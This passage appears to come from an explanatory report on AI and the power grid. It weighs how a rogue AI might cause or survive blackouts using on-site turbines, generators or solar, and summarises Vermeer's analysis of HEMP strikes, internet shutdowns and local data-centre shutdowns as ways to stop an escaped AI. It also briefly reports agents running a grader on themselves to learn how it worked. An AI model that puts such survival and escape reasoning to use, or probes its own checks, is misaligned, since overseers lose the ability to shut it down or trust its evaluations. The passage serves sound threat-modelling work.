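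An AI could also try to black out everyone except itself. To do this with a cascade, it would have to predict where the cascade would stop, which nobody can do reliably. It could instead rely on data centres that generate their own power. In 2025, for example, officials in Memphis allowed xAI to run 15 gas turbines with a total capacity of about 250 megawatts. But on-site turbines still need gas, and the wells and pipelines that supply it partly depend on the grid. The AI would also need working communications to do much outside the data centre.

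An AI could survive on far less power than it normally uses if it only had to keep a few copies running. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which a generator could supply with 65 litres of diesel a day, though large models may need several such servers. A few small generators with stored fuel, or several hundred solar panels with batteries, could keep an AI running through a blackout, but with a tiny fraction of its former computing power. An AI's dependence on electricity is therefore a much stronger reason for it not to disrupt the grid if it needs thousands of copies working at once than if it only needs to last until the power returns.

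To do without the grid permanently, an AI would need its own power supply, spare parts and repair robots. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 400 megawatts of solar panels, if they averaged a quarter of their maximum output, plus batteries for nights and cloudy weeks. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 62% would still work after five years, but making new ones requires some of the most complex factories in the world. An AI would need years to build all this, and people might notice during that time.

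The simplest reason an AI might disrupt power it depends on is misjudgement. It might expect a brief, local outage and set off a cascade, or fail to realise that its data centre depended on the substation it had disabled. The AI in "CyberChain Reaction" doesn't know that it is undermining the services it is supposed to protect. An AI also may not care whether it keeps running. According to the Center for AI Safety, some agents in the Hugging Face incident ran the grader on themselves to learn how it worked, although a failing grade could have ended their run. An agent that will stop when its task is finished has little reason to care whether there is power after that.

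The dependence argument therefore gives some reassurance about a well-informed AI that plans for the long term, but much less about one that is desperate, mistaken or indifferent to its own survival.

### Cutting the power or the internet to stop an AI

People might also cause a blackout to stop an AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do quickly and alone if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. The options included a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) and a global internet shutdown, and he doubted that either would work.

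The high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be meant to destroy the electronics running the AI. Vermeer focused on E1, the fast part of the pulse. At E1's peak, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, enough to ruin some small components. A metal-sided building without windows would cut the field to a tenth, which would reduce the voltage to 50. Large data centres may have similar protection. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

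Covering a large area would also take many weapons. Vermeer estimated that one explosion produces more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out over time because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

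The grid would probably suffer more than the data centres, since long lines pick up more of the pulse than short wires. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while the AI might survive in shielded machines or be restored from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that a HEMP might not be a viable option, and that cutting power to particular data centres or a region would probably be better if the authorities knew where the AI was.

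A global internet shutdown would try to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

| Method | What it would do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that large networks announce to each other | Make most of the internet unreachable | Many of these networks are outside the United States, and an AI might set up other routes |
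| Shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers | Make most address lookups fail after about a day | An AI could use the numbers directly |
| Disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | Disrupt most traffic if it hit the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables | More than 1,000 exchanges, private links and satellites would offer other paths |

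The domain name system looked the easiest to shut down, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers are American and the others are in allied countries. But it exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might hamper people more than it would the AI.

Any of these methods would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control. A shutdown could cause power cuts, since some utilities run their control software in the cloud. A shutdown also wouldn't remove copies of the AI from machines it had already reached, and people would have to track those copies down without the internet. Vermeer thought specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power were relatively more promising, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control.

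Officials might not know at first whether an AI, another country or an ordinary fault had caused an outage. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need that emerged was to work out who or what was responsible. A government could start a war if it blamed another country for an AI's attack, or shut down its own infrastructure needlessly if it mistook an ordinary fault for such an attack.

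Vermeer left local measures out of his analysis, though he said they were likely to be critical to an overall strategy. Cutting a data centre's grid connection wouldn't immediately stop an AI running there. When data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid in July 2024, they kept running on their own power for hours. Staff would also have to shut down the batteries, diesel generators and any gas turbines on site. Governments and data centre owners could plan such a shutdown in advance at little cost, and unlike a HEMP, it would leave the public's electricity on. It would work only if they acted before the AI had copied itself elsewhere.
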